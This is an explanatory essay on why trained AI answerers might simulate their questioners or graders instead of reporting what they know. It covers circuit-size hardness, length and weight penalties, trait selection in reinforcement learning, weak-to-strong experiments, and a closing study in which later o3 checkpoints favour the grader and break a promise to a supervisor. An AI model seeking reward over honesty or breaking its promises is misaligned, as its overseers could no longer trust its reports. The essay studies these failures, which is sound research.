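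How much this matters depends on how many of the questioner's beliefs affect interpretation. In the earlier example, the questioner's model takes 306,000 bits and the translation 45,000. Let M be the length of the knowledge of language that both reporters need, and b the part of the questioner's model that the honest reporter needs for interpretation. Ignoring the inference procedure, the lengths are

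honest: M + b + 45,000

simulator: M + 306,000

If interpreting the questions requires none of the questioner's model (b = 0), the honest reporter is 261,000 bits shorter than the simulator. The two are the same length when b reaches 261,000, about 85% of the questioner's model. If interpretation requires the whole model, the simulator is 45,000 bits shorter, which is the length of the translation.

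The effect on running time can be more abrupt. In the earlier example, the honest reporter took three steps to look up the diamond, while the simulator took a million steps of inference. If the honest reporter has to run the same inference to interpret the question, it takes 1,000,003 steps and is no longer faster. A circuit that ran this inference would already have the questioner's opinion on a wire, and copying it to the output would take no extra gates.

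Developers can avoid most of this interpretation by asking simpler questions. A reporter that only ever receives "Is the diamond in the vault?" can store the question's meaning once and never needs to work out what a particular speaker has in mind. People could also do the interpreting themselves by choosing from a fixed list of precisely worded questions. The reporter would then need no gates for interpretation, but it couldn't understand ordinary conversation.

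The rest of the system may still contain a model of the questioner. According to Christiano and colleagues, one sufficient condition for saying that a model understands a question is that it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the terms mean. A system that meets this condition already has much of what it would need to simulate the questioner.

### Three ways to share knowledge of people

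An honest answerer and a model of people need some of the same information, so Christiano considered three ways to make them share it. In his diagrams of these, H is the model of people, f⁺ is the honest way of answering, and L is knowledge that both could use, such as the meanings of words or what a cat is.

In **H ← L → f⁺**, the system learns L once and builds both H and f⁺ from it. In the party example, L contains the meanings of "man" and "martini", H adds what the guest has seen, and f⁺ adds what is in the glasses. Christiano found this common account the most intuitive, partly because training might discover the division by itself. As described earlier, however, a model of neurons may contain no separate L, and training may not produce a system that uses L to answer honestly.

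In **H → f? ← f⁺**, the system learns H and f⁺ separately, and a test f? checks that they are consistent, as in the agreement test in Christiano's two-stage proposal. He worried that training might not be able to recover the shared bits as it went along. Suppose a model studies brain scans for a long time before it learns to answer questions the way people do. To find out how much the test saves, training would have to go through many other ways the scans could have looked. It has no way to determine whether a partly specified brain would pass, so it has to fill in nearly everything before the test is informative.

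In the **H → f⁺** approach, the system extracts honest answers from the model of people or builds them from its parts. Christiano thought this would naturally resemble *imitative generalization*, in which training searches for the additions to people's knowledge that would help them predict best, and people then use those additions to answer questions. He didn't see how to make this approach work by itself and planned to combine it with the others.

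The martini question doesn't quite fit the first diagram. The guest's mistake about the glass belongs in H, because it isn't part of what "martini" means, but f⁺ needs it to identify the man. So H needs a path to the interpretation step that doesn't continue to the answer. The third diagram has an arrow from H to f⁺, but nothing stops the guest's conclusions from reaching f⁺ too. Sharing can therefore make an honest answerer smaller, but it doesn't ensure that the answerer is honest.

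### Penalizing reporters that help to predict beliefs

Some entrants in the 2022 contest wanted to detect simulators by what they contain. One test, mentioned in the section on minimal circuits, is whether a reporter's activations help a second model predict people's behaviour. The Alignment Research Center lists two others. Developers could measure how much they would have to alter the reporter before it predicted people well, or look for structural similarities between the reporter and a known predictor of people. One entry proposed training the reporter to defeat a detector that uses the reporter's activations to predict those of a separate model of human beliefs.

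The simplest version of the test penalizes honest answers, because competent people usually believe the truth. Suppose the diamond is in the vault on half of the nights, and the questioner judges correctly 99% of the time, whether or not it is there. Without seeing an answer, a predictor has one bit of uncertainty per night about the questioner's belief. A simulator's answer removes the whole bit, and an honest answer removes 0.92 bits, so a penalty on how much an answer helps predict that belief would treat the two almost alike.

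The Alignment Research Center notes that the test needs a definition that distinguishes predicting people from reporting well. Developers could test predictions on questions that people are uncertain about, or predictions of how uncertain people are. If the questioner gives tampering a probability of 30%, an honest "yes" or "no" reveals little about that number, but a simulator has to compute something like it.

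Even this version would penalize an honest reporter that can interpret the martini question, because such a reporter represents what the guest thinks is in the glass, and perhaps how sure the guest is. Training could reduce the penalty by removing this information, but the reporter would then answer about the man on the terrace. Developers could instead apply the penalty only to the step that consults the facts. A simulator could then avoid the penalty by doing its inference in the interpretation step and passing on a question about the video.

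The contest organizers rejected the idea for a different reason. As described earlier, a scrambled simulator can evade the test. A size penalty discourages scrambling only up to a point. If simulation takes a million gates and honest translation takes ten billion, scrambling can make a simulator almost 10,000 times larger and still leave it smaller than the honest translator. The organizers applied the same counterexample to two related proposals, which would have penalized any reporter that developers could easily adapt for many different predictors.

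The penalty might be more useful for a reporter that answers one fixed question, since an honest one wouldn't need to use the questioner's beliefs to interpret it. If the reporter still helped predict people's uncertainty, that would be more suspicious, though a scrambled simulator would still avoid the penalty.

### Whether language models keep belief and fact apart

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested parts of this division of labour in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, using stories in which a character may hold a false belief. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's activations. The probes recovered both what was true in the story and what the character believed, and altering the activations along the directions they had found changed how well the models reasoned about beliefs. So even fairly small models can represent a belief separately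 from the facts. The experiments don't show whether a model would report the belief or the facts if its training labels had always agreed with both.

Questions with false presuppositions are closer to Donnellan's examples. "Why did the guard leave at midnight?" presupposes that the guard left, and an honest answerer has to notice this assumption and check it. In *CREPE*, a 2023 study, Yu, Min and colleagues found false presuppositions in 25% of the questions they collected from online forums. The question-answering systems they tested were moderately good at identifying what a question presupposed but struggled to judge whether it was true. Much of the difficulty was finding relevant evidence. A system without that evidence may accept a false presupposition because it can't check it, so these failures don't show that the systems had adopted the questioner's beliefs.

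Other tests use direct questions about the belief. If a user says "I believe that p" and then asks "Do I believe that p?", the correct answer is "yes", whether or not p is true. Suzgun, Zou and colleagues tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). All had systematic trouble acknowledging a user's false beliefs. When the belief was false, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and that of DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

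When asked what the user believes, these models seem to let the facts override the belief. A model may be interpreting "Do I believe that p?" as "Is p true?" and then answering that question correctly. A questioner simulator would make the opposite mistake and report the user's belief when asked about the facts. The results are therefore no evidence that the models simulate their users, but they do show that a model can confuse a question about belief with a question about fact even when the wording is explicit.

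The models' difficulty depends partly on whose belief it is. According to the leaderboard for *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), which reported earlier results from the same project, models were 80.7% accurate on tasks about another person's beliefs but only 54.4% accurate on tasks about the user's own. Training that rewards models for correcting users' mistakes might explain this gap, because it could teach them to treat any false statement by a user as a request for a correction. An inability to represent false beliefs wouldn't explain the gap.

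## What training selects instead of the true minimum

Most of the comparisons so far assume that developers can obtain the smallest, shortest or fastest answerer that fits their labels. In practice, developers use gradient descent, which makes many small changes to a network's weights until the network scores well. The result may be much larger than the minimum, and training may have penalized something other than the number of gates, bits or steps.

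### Finding the smallest circuit

Complexity theorists call the search for the smallest circuit the *minimum circuit size problem*. The original version takes a complete table of a function's outputs and asks whether some circuit with at most s gates computes the function. Developers who train a reporter have only a list of labelled examples. *NP-Hardness of Circuit Minimization for Multi-Output Functions* (Ilango, Loff and Oliveira, 2020) defines a version for this case, which asks whether some circuit with at most s gates gives the right output on every listed input, whatever it outputs on the others.

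We can easily check a proposed circuit by running it on each example, but finding one is harder. The 100-gate circuit in our first comparison of size and length took at most 1,600 bits to write down, so a search through all circuits of that size might have to try 2^1,600. Clever methods can skip most candidates, but the problem is *NP-hard*: a method that solved every case in polynomial time would yield a polynomial-time method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and P would equal NP. Ilango and colleagues point out that earlier work in learning theory contained a simple proof that the problem is NP-hard. They also show that a fast way to decide whether a small enough circuit exists would give a fast way to find one.

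Rahul Ilango's 2020 theorem no longer shows that the problem is hard when the examples arrive as a full table with blanks instead of a list. He proved that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the table version if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, meaning that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. This was stronger than a hardness result for the list version, because polynomial time means polynomial in the length of the input, so an algorithm has much more time to work on the table. With 20 input bits, the table has about a million entries even if developers have labelled only 1,000 of them. The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation with a machine-checked proof, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for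 3-SAT* (2026).

But Shuichi Hirahara had proved in 2022, without assuming the hypothesis, that the table version is NP-hard under randomized reductions (translations between problems that may use random choices). His result and the one for lists still stand. Neither rules out an algorithm that takes more than polynomial but less than exponential time.

For complete tables, NP-hardness was still an open question in 2021. *The Non-Hardness of Approximating Circuit Size* (Allender, Ilango and Vafa, 2021) cites other evidence that this version is hard, including a proof that a fast algorithm for it would rule out *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and which cryptography depends on. If one-way functions exist, the paper adds, some approximate versions have no fast algorithm either, so settling for a rough estimate of the minimum may not help. Ilango and colleagues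 did, however, prove NP-hardness for complete tables with several output bits, which is closer to a reporter that writes sentences.

All these results are about the worst case. Developers only need a method that works on their own data, which may be much easier. Despite the hardness, they can also still compare two reporters they already have.

If training misses the exact minimum, any guarantee that applies only to that minimum is weaker. Suppose the smallest circuit that fits the labels is honest and has ten billion gates. A circuit just 0.1% larger has room for ten million more, enough to add the check from the earlier example, which makes the circuit misbehave once it receives the factors of RSA-2048. If training can only get within 1% of the minimum, developers can infer little about the circuit they have from a proof that the minimal circuit is harmless. They would need a proof that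 covers every circuit near the minimum, or a reason why training removes this kind of excess.

### Every forward pass takes the same time

A *forward pass* is one run of a network from input to output. In a language model, each pass produces one *token*, a word or part of a word. A standard network uses all its weights on every pass, at roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, so a network with a billion weights does about two billion operations per token, however easy the question is. Some networks send each token through only a few specialized blocks, but usually the same number of blocks each time.

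In our running example, the honest reporter takes three steps to find the diamond and the simulator takes a million. If both computations fit inside the network, they take the same time to run and have the same loss, so gradient descent doesn't favor the one with fewer steps. Ordinary training sets λ to zero in the formula that added λ × running time to the loss.

Speed starts to matter when the network is too small for one of the computations. A network with 60 layers can't fit the simulator that revises its guesses a hundred times, which needs at least a hundred layers. The honest search through ten trillion points needs only 44 layers, but it takes trillions of gates and may not fit either. Training then selects between approximations, such as a simulator that stops after 50 rounds and a translator that reads only some of the points. The better choice is whichever loses less accuracy on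 the labelled questions, and the running times of the full versions don't determine which one that is.

Limited capacity also indirectly penalizes computation. A general-purpose network uses the same weights for many tasks, so the weights that simulate questioners could serve other tasks instead. If reassigning them would reduce the loss on those tasks by more than it would increase the loss on question answering, training will tend to shrink the simulator. However, a model of people is useful for many tasks involving human-written text. A simulator that reuses such a model needs little extra capacity, so it regains the advantage of parameter sharing.

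### Small weights are not the same as few gates

Developers often use one explicit penalty, weight decay. In the simplest training methods, it is the same as adding a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss.

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues used this penalty to explain *grokking*. In a typical case, a small network learns addition modulo a fixed number from part of the addition table. It soon gets every training example right but fails on the rest of the table. After a long stretch of training with no apparent progress, it begins to get the rest right too.

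Varma and colleagues explain the delay by supposing that the network contains two circuits, one that memorizes the examples and one that computes the sum. Both fit the training data, but log loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the correct answers. More confidence requires larger *logits*, the scores that the network converts into probabilities. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so training gradually favours the circuit that produces larger logits with weights of the same size. They call this circuit more *efficient*. The circuit that computes the sum is more efficient but takes longer to learn, so memorization comes first.

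Varma and colleagues' main prediction was that memorizing is more efficient than computing sums below a critical dataset size. Memorizing another example takes more weight, while a circuit that computes sums already covers the new example. A network that has already grokked should therefore go back to memorizing if its training continues on a dataset smaller than the critical size. When Varma and colleagues tested this, the network's accuracy on unseen examples collapsed, an effect they named "ungrokking". With datasets near the critical size, they also found networks that improved late but only partly.

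Weight decay can't be the whole explanation for grokking, since Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues later produced it in a network trained without any. They attributed the delay to the network switching from adjusting its initial features to learning new ones. Huang, Hu and colleagues extended the account of competing circuits to networks of different sizes.

Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, so it can favour a circuit with more parts. Suppose a reporter has to read a signal from the predictor with a total weight of 1. If one unit carries the signal, the squared weight is 1. If 100 units carry identical copies, the reporter can read each with a weight of 0.01, and the squared weights add up to only 0.01, even though there are 100 times as many connections. Weight decay therefore favours signals that the predictor represents strongly or many times over. The predictor probably represents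 what the video will show in one of these ways, because it has to output the video. It might represent the location of a stolen diamond more weakly, which would give an advantage to reporters that rely on the video.

If the labels are perfect, the critical dataset size doesn't separate our two reporters, because neither has to memorize anything. When labellers make mistakes, an honest reporter that carries a list of them is partly a memorizer, and its list grows with the data. We can estimate the turning point in bits, using the earlier examples. Mistakes in 1% of the labels add about 8,080 bits to the honest reporter's total for every 100,000 questions. The self-contained simulator's description is 261,000 bits longer than the honest reporter's, so the two totals are equal at about 3.2 million questions. Beyond that, more data favours the simulator, which is the wrong circuit. This argument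 has the same form as the one for critical dataset size, but nobody has shown that weight decay would put the turning point in the same place.

### When developers charge for reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token takes another forward pass, so total computation varies from answer to answer, and a penalty on length directly penalizes computation time.

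Moonshot AI's report on its model Kimi k1.5 (2025) gives one formula. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and each attempt gets a length bonus b:

b = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct attempt receives the length bonus b. An incorrect attempt receives the lower of b and zero, so a short wrong answer gets no bonus. Training multiplies the result by a weight and adds it to the reward for being correct. If three correct attempts take 400, 800 and 1,200 tokens, their bonuses are 0.5, 0 and −0.5 before weighting. Moonshot found that the length penalty could slow learning at first, so it phased the penalty in.

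*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), by Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette, also rewards short correct answers over long ones. Their models learned to adjust the amount of reasoning to the problem's difficulty, and used far fewer tokens while keeping most of their accuracy. These results come from problems with known answers, on which an honest reporter and a questioner simulator would both be correct.

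A length penalty would discourage simulation if the model wrote the simulation out. An attempt that uses 800 tokens to work out what the questioner will conclude would score lower than one that reads off the diamond's position and answers. But the penalty depends only on the number of passes, so training could move the simulation into passes that the model makes anyway. The simulation would then add nothing to the penalty until depth or capacity runs out. The formula above also compares attempts only with one another, so it has no effect when they are all equally long.

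An honest answer can also be longer than a false one, because explaining an unfamiliar trick takes more words than saying that the diamond is safe. Whether a length penalty helps therefore depends on where the model does its reasoning and how much it has to explain.

### How a habit spreads through training

Penalties are only part of what shapes these models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training raises the probability of attempts that earn a high reward. Habits that tend to occur in those attempts become more common, even if the reward doesn't depend on them.

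Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that George Price introduced in evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 if an attempt shows a certain trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the attempt's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If T is the share of attempts that show the trait, then

change in T = average of (ω × s) − (average of ω) × (average of s)

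The right-hand side is the covariance of ω and s. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts involve predicting what the evaluator will accept, and one training step multiplies the probability of those attempts by 1.2 and of all others by 0.95. The average of ω is 1, as it must be, and the average of ω × s is 0.24. The covariance is therefore 0.24 − 1 × 0.20 = 0.04, so the share of attempts that involve this prediction rises from 20% to 24%.

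The equation is exact for traits we can identify from the attempt itself. For traits inside the network, it needs a second term, because the same text can produce different internal activity after the weights change. Either way, the equation describes a step that has already happened, so forecasting a whole training run would require further assumptions.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a small language model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Except in a control run, each prompt mentioned that another person had suggested one of the four answers. The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. After 100 training updates, they gave each model 512 questions with wrong suggestions, then changed which wrong answer the prompt suggested.

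When the training suggestions had been right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion and changed their answers when the suggestion changed. In the other runs, the suggestion had almost no effect. The equation's estimates came within 0.033 of the final measured changes.

With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so copying a suggestion that is right half the time doubles the score without any arithmetic. Doing the sums correctly would score 100% and earn twice the reward of copying, but these short runs produced the copying habit, which was easy to strengthen. Copying a suggestion is more like copying the guard's note than simulating an evaluator, but the result is a reason not to assume that training finds the best answerer, let alone the smallest.

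A habit also has to be present before training can select it. In a simpler simulation with a fixed set of possible answers, Soubki and colleagues note that a trait can't spread if none of the answers show it, however well it would correlate with the reward. Rarity is less of an obstacle. Suppose each update multiplies the odds of a habit by 1.001. A habit that starts in 1% of attempts reaches 50% after about 4,600 updates. One that is a hundred times rarer, starting in 0.01% of attempts, needs only about twice as many, 9,200.

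### Varied training and general habits

The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when *reward-seeking*, the habit of working out how to earn reward and acting on it, spreads during training. In the model, each attempt uses either reward-seeking or a *local skill* that belongs to one training environment. Both improve with practice, and practice in one environment can carry over to others. With one environment, reward-seeking wins if it starts with a higher success rate and the local skill doesn't improve too quickly, or if reward-seeking improves quickly enough to catch up. With more environments, reward-seeking also improves through any practice that carries over between them.

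In the essay's simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments were needed for it to take over. This holds if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as local skills do. The model makes other strong assumptions, for instance that getting better at a local skill doesn't help a reward-seeker, and it leaves out penalties on reasoning length. A commenter suggested adding a penalty for each skill. Reward-seeking that was only added to the local skills wouldn't justify its penalty, but a general skill that replaced many local ones could incur a smaller penalty than all of them together.

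Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses the question with a more formal framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common so they can be compared, and the team tested it on several reinforcement-learning setups. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

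Simple arithmetic shows why this might happen. Suppose developers can afford 10,000 attempts and divide them equally among environments. A local skill gets practice only in its own environment, while a general habit also gains from the others. For simplicity, we assume that every attempt gives practice in both:

| Environments | Practice for each local skill | Practice for a general habit, if all of it carries over | If a tenth carries over |
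|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,900 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,090 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,009 |

Varied training gives each local skill less practice, but the general habit still gets most, or at least some, of its practice. Hubinger's merged task is similar, because a learner becomes smaller than a table of stored policies once there are enough tasks.

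A model can use the same habit of predicting what the grader will accept whether it is writing an essay, fixing a program or answering a question about a diamond. But an honest reporter's translation rules are partly specific to each task, because a rule that finds diamonds in the predictor doesn't help to find a software bug. On this comparison, varied training favours the simulator.

But a model can also learn a general habit of honesty, in which it looks up what it has already worked out and reports it, across subjects. If honest reporting and predicting the grader earn the same reward in every environment, selection by reward doesn't separate them, however varied the training is. Predictable mistakes by the graders would favour predicting the grader. Varied graders might favour honesty, because a model of one person's judgement is of little use when the next reward comes from a proof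 checker or a test of whether a program runs. A general predictor of evaluators would have to identify the grader each time and work out what it accepts, which for an accurate proof checker means finding a correct proof.

So the prediction of van der Weij and colleagues doesn't imply that varied training must produce questioner simulators. Behavioural tests for grader-pleasing have given mixed results. Apollo and OpenAI found an effect that vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, failed to reproduce in the open model Olmo 3. The starting model matters too. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics in reinforcement learning. Language models first learn to predict what people write, so a habit of predicting people's answers may have a head start over a habit of reporting what the model has worked out.

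## Do trained answerers copy their labellers?

Several research groups have trained models on flawed answers, or on rewards from a flawed judge, and counted how often the models repeated the flaws. None checked whether the trained model was the smallest or fastest available, so their experiments are evidence only about what ordinary training produces.

A repeated mistake can have several causes. In the green-light example, the labeller writes "yes" after a theft because the light is still on. A model that also answers "yes" may be simulating the labeller. It may be following a shallow rule about the light. Or it may have missed the theft itself. Two checks would help to tell these apart:

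| Why the model answers "yes" | Does it represent the theft? | Does its answer change when it learns that the labeller no longer trusts the light? |
|---|---|---|
| It simulates the labeller | Usually | Yes |
| It follows a shallow rule | Usually | No |
| It missed the theft | No | No |

Few experiments make both checks.

### Strong students of weak supervisors

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used small models to supervise large ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much compute as training the smallest.

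For each task, they trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. To find the student's ceiling, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Their measure of success was

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied every label would recover none of it.

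| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, so they weren't simply copying. But in many cases they agreed with the supervisor on more questions than the supervisor got right, so they did copy some mistakes. If a supervisor gets 70% of yes/no questions right, a student that agrees with it on 80% must share its mistake on at least 10% of the questions.

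Some of this agreement may be plain error, since a weak and a strong model of the same family can fail on the same question without either copying the other. *CritICL* (2026) compares the kinds of mistakes that such models make. The rank correlation was 0.91 for Qwen models and 0.88 for Llama models, where 1 would mean that the kinds of mistakes had the same order of frequency in both.

When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. Plain error doesn't explain that fall, and the student couldn't have been memorizing examples it had already seen, so it was probably learning the supervisor's habits. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong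 Generalization* also warns against training a strong model for too long on weak labels.

Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. This is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues doubt the result will hold for human labellers. Their students had never practised predicting small models, whereas language models learn from a great deal of human writing and may be very good at predicting what people will say.

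### Rewarding the student for trusting itself

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers:

loss = (1 − α) × log loss on the supervisor's label + α × log loss on the student's own best guess

The weight α rose during the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the typical share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, and a few matched the correct answers more often than they matched the labels they had trained on.

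This loss favours the student's existing answers, which helps only if they are mostly right. It doesn't favour a small or fast answerer. The study came closest to doing that in some preliminary tests. One used stronger weight decay, and another restricted training so that far fewer numbers could describe the change to the model. Neither gave a significant improvement. This is weak evidence against a simplicity penalty, because these students were already poor at copying their labellers and so had less to gain from one.

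The experiments also suggest that the truth was fairly easy to read from the students' activations, and that training on the supervisor's flawed labels made it easier. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels was 72% accurate on the original model's activations. The same kind of probe reached 78% after the model had trained on the flawed labels, compared with 82% for a model fully trained on correct labels. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers, so the student didn't always report the truth that could be extracted from its activations.

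Students probably can't outdo their supervisors on a task unless they learned something about it beforehand. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves this for a simplified mathematical model and supports it with tests on hundreds of snapshots of language models taken during pre-training.

### Mistakes that are easy to copy

The result changes when the student can easily reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers that judged answers to science questions. The supervisor could use only some of a language model's features and the student could use all of them, so the student could match the supervisor exactly. The student agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right, and it was hardly more accurate than the supervisor.

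They then replaced the supervisor's mistakes with random ones at the same rate, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random mistakes to the systematic ones, the student didn't copy the random ones and was about as accurate as the original supervisor. This fits the theory described earlier, in which a student copies the mistakes it can represent.

In a more extreme test with full language models, every prompt ended with the supervisor's verdict, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Students recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. With the confidence term, they recovered about 5%, compared with about 80% on the original tasks.

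Copying a verdict from the prompt, like copying the guard's note from the predictor, doesn't require the student to simulate anyone. The experiment therefore shows that training can select a shallow rule when one matches the labels. It doesn't show whether training would select a full simulation of the labeller, which takes much more work.

Later studies identify other factors that affect what a student learns. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses supervisors that have learned misleading associations, as the labeller has with the green light. It proves that a student picks up fewer of the features behind these associations when it represents those features differently from its supervisor. *SIMIT* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, notes that wrong labels do more damage on questions the model already gets wrong. A review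 in *Trust Functions* (2026) concludes that students of weak supervisors still perform worse than models trained on correct labels, partly because they inherit systematic mistakes.

### Using a model of the labeller to correct the labels

In the 2026 Anthropic study *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find better ways to train a four-billion-parameter student model with a half-billion-parameter supervisor. The task was to predict which chatbot reply people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 23% of the performance gap. Nine Claude agents working in parallel recovered 97% in five days.

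One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, contains an explicit model of the supervisor's mistakes. It estimates how likely the supervisor is to give each label when the true answer is y, then applies Bayes' rule:

P(y | label) ∝ P(label | y) × P(y)

Here P(y) is the student's own estimate of the answer, and the method adjusts P(label | y) for features of the question, such as the supervisor's confidence. Suppose the supervisor labels 90% of some kind of question "yes", regardless of the correct answer. A "yes" label then carries no information about the correct answer, and the student keeps its estimate. A questioner simulator would use the same knowledge to predict the supervisor's "yes" and repeat it. So a system can model its labeller without being dishonest.

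The agents' search used the correct labels indirectly, because they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how much of the gap they had recovered. Developers wouldn't have such scores for questions that nobody can check. The best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another method failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried the method based on Bayes' rule on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with production data, it gained half a point, which was within the noise.

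A student can score high without reporting what it knows. On the mathematics task, the agents found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. On the coding task, they grouped solutions by the model that wrote them and found that some groups were right more often. Using these rules to pick correct answers in the test requires no understanding of the problem, and the rules could fail elsewhere.

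### Christiano's test of whether honesty generalizes

In a 2021 note, *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano proposed a direct test using a language model trained on a lot of English and French text but few translations. The model must have learned something about French grammar, word meanings and tone, because it uses all three to predict text. Researchers would train it to answer questions in English about French grammar and meaning, then ask it about tone and have bilingual people grade the answers.

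Christiano guessed that this would fail, but that it was much more likely to work if training also rewarded plausible answers about tone. People who speak no French can still reject an answer that ignores the question or contradicts the literal meaning of the sentence. The remaining candidates are models that tell the truth and models that bluff well:

| | Grammar | Meaning | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
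| Uses the knowledge to predict text | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives plausible answers | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives accurate answers | Trained | Trained | Tested |

He put the chance of a strong positive result at perhaps 50%. He expected models like GPT-3 to fail for more ordinary reasons first, so a failure wouldn't have convinced him that the model was telling people what they wanted to hear. A success would also have been ambiguous, because the training text includes people answering questions about French honestly. He thought a game such as Go would be a more convincing subject.

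Later researchers ran related tests, but they mostly divided questions by difficulty or subject. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before, or slightly worse. Their failures on the hardest puzzles may be plain error, since the test doesn't show that the models knew the right moves.

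Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, ran an experiment closer to Christiano's test. They trained a linear probe on a language model's activations, using simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then applied it to harder subjects. Given one safe and one malicious computer command, the probe would rank them correctly about 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model.

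They also tested methods that use no human labels and so might seem immune to copying. An earlier method of this kind, from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), trained a model on labels that were consistent according to the model itself. It matched training on correct labels on two benchmarks and beat training on crowdsourced labels on a third.

But Canavan and colleagues suspected that such benchmarks were too easy because no other feature was more salient than truth. They gave a model two solutions to each mathematics problem and added a note that some character agreed with a randomly chosen one. Most methods, with and without labels, lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed the result by less than 5 points. In another test, they asked the model whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly every method sorted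 the statements more by political leaning than by truth.

These methods picked up whatever was prominent in the model's activations. They weren't learning to copy a labeller, since no labeller had rewarded agreement with the character. Someone's opinion can be more prominent in the activations than the truth, which would give a questioner simulator or a shallow rule an advantage over an honest reporter. The study used prompts and probes without fine-tuning the model, so it doesn't show what a fully trained reporter would do.

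### When the grader and the user want different things

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied whether models follow their users and developers or the automated grader that scores them in training. Good behaviour usually satisfies all three, so the researchers changed what the models believed.

They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of each model on them. One copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that users prefer single ones. The other learned the reverse. If the first copy then uses double quotes more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The documents described both preferences because a helpful model told only about the grader's might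 infer that users want the same thing.

The team measured the difference in log-odds. If p₁ is the rate of a behaviour when the grader prefers it and p₂ the rate when the other party does,

gap = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

A positive gap means the model favours the grader. The test covered four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. It used three choices of coding style, 14 coding evaluations, and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law.

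On average, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the others. The gaps within pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less, so later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to everything in the documents. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

Another experiment set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to complete its work:

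| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing and leadership wanted honesty | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

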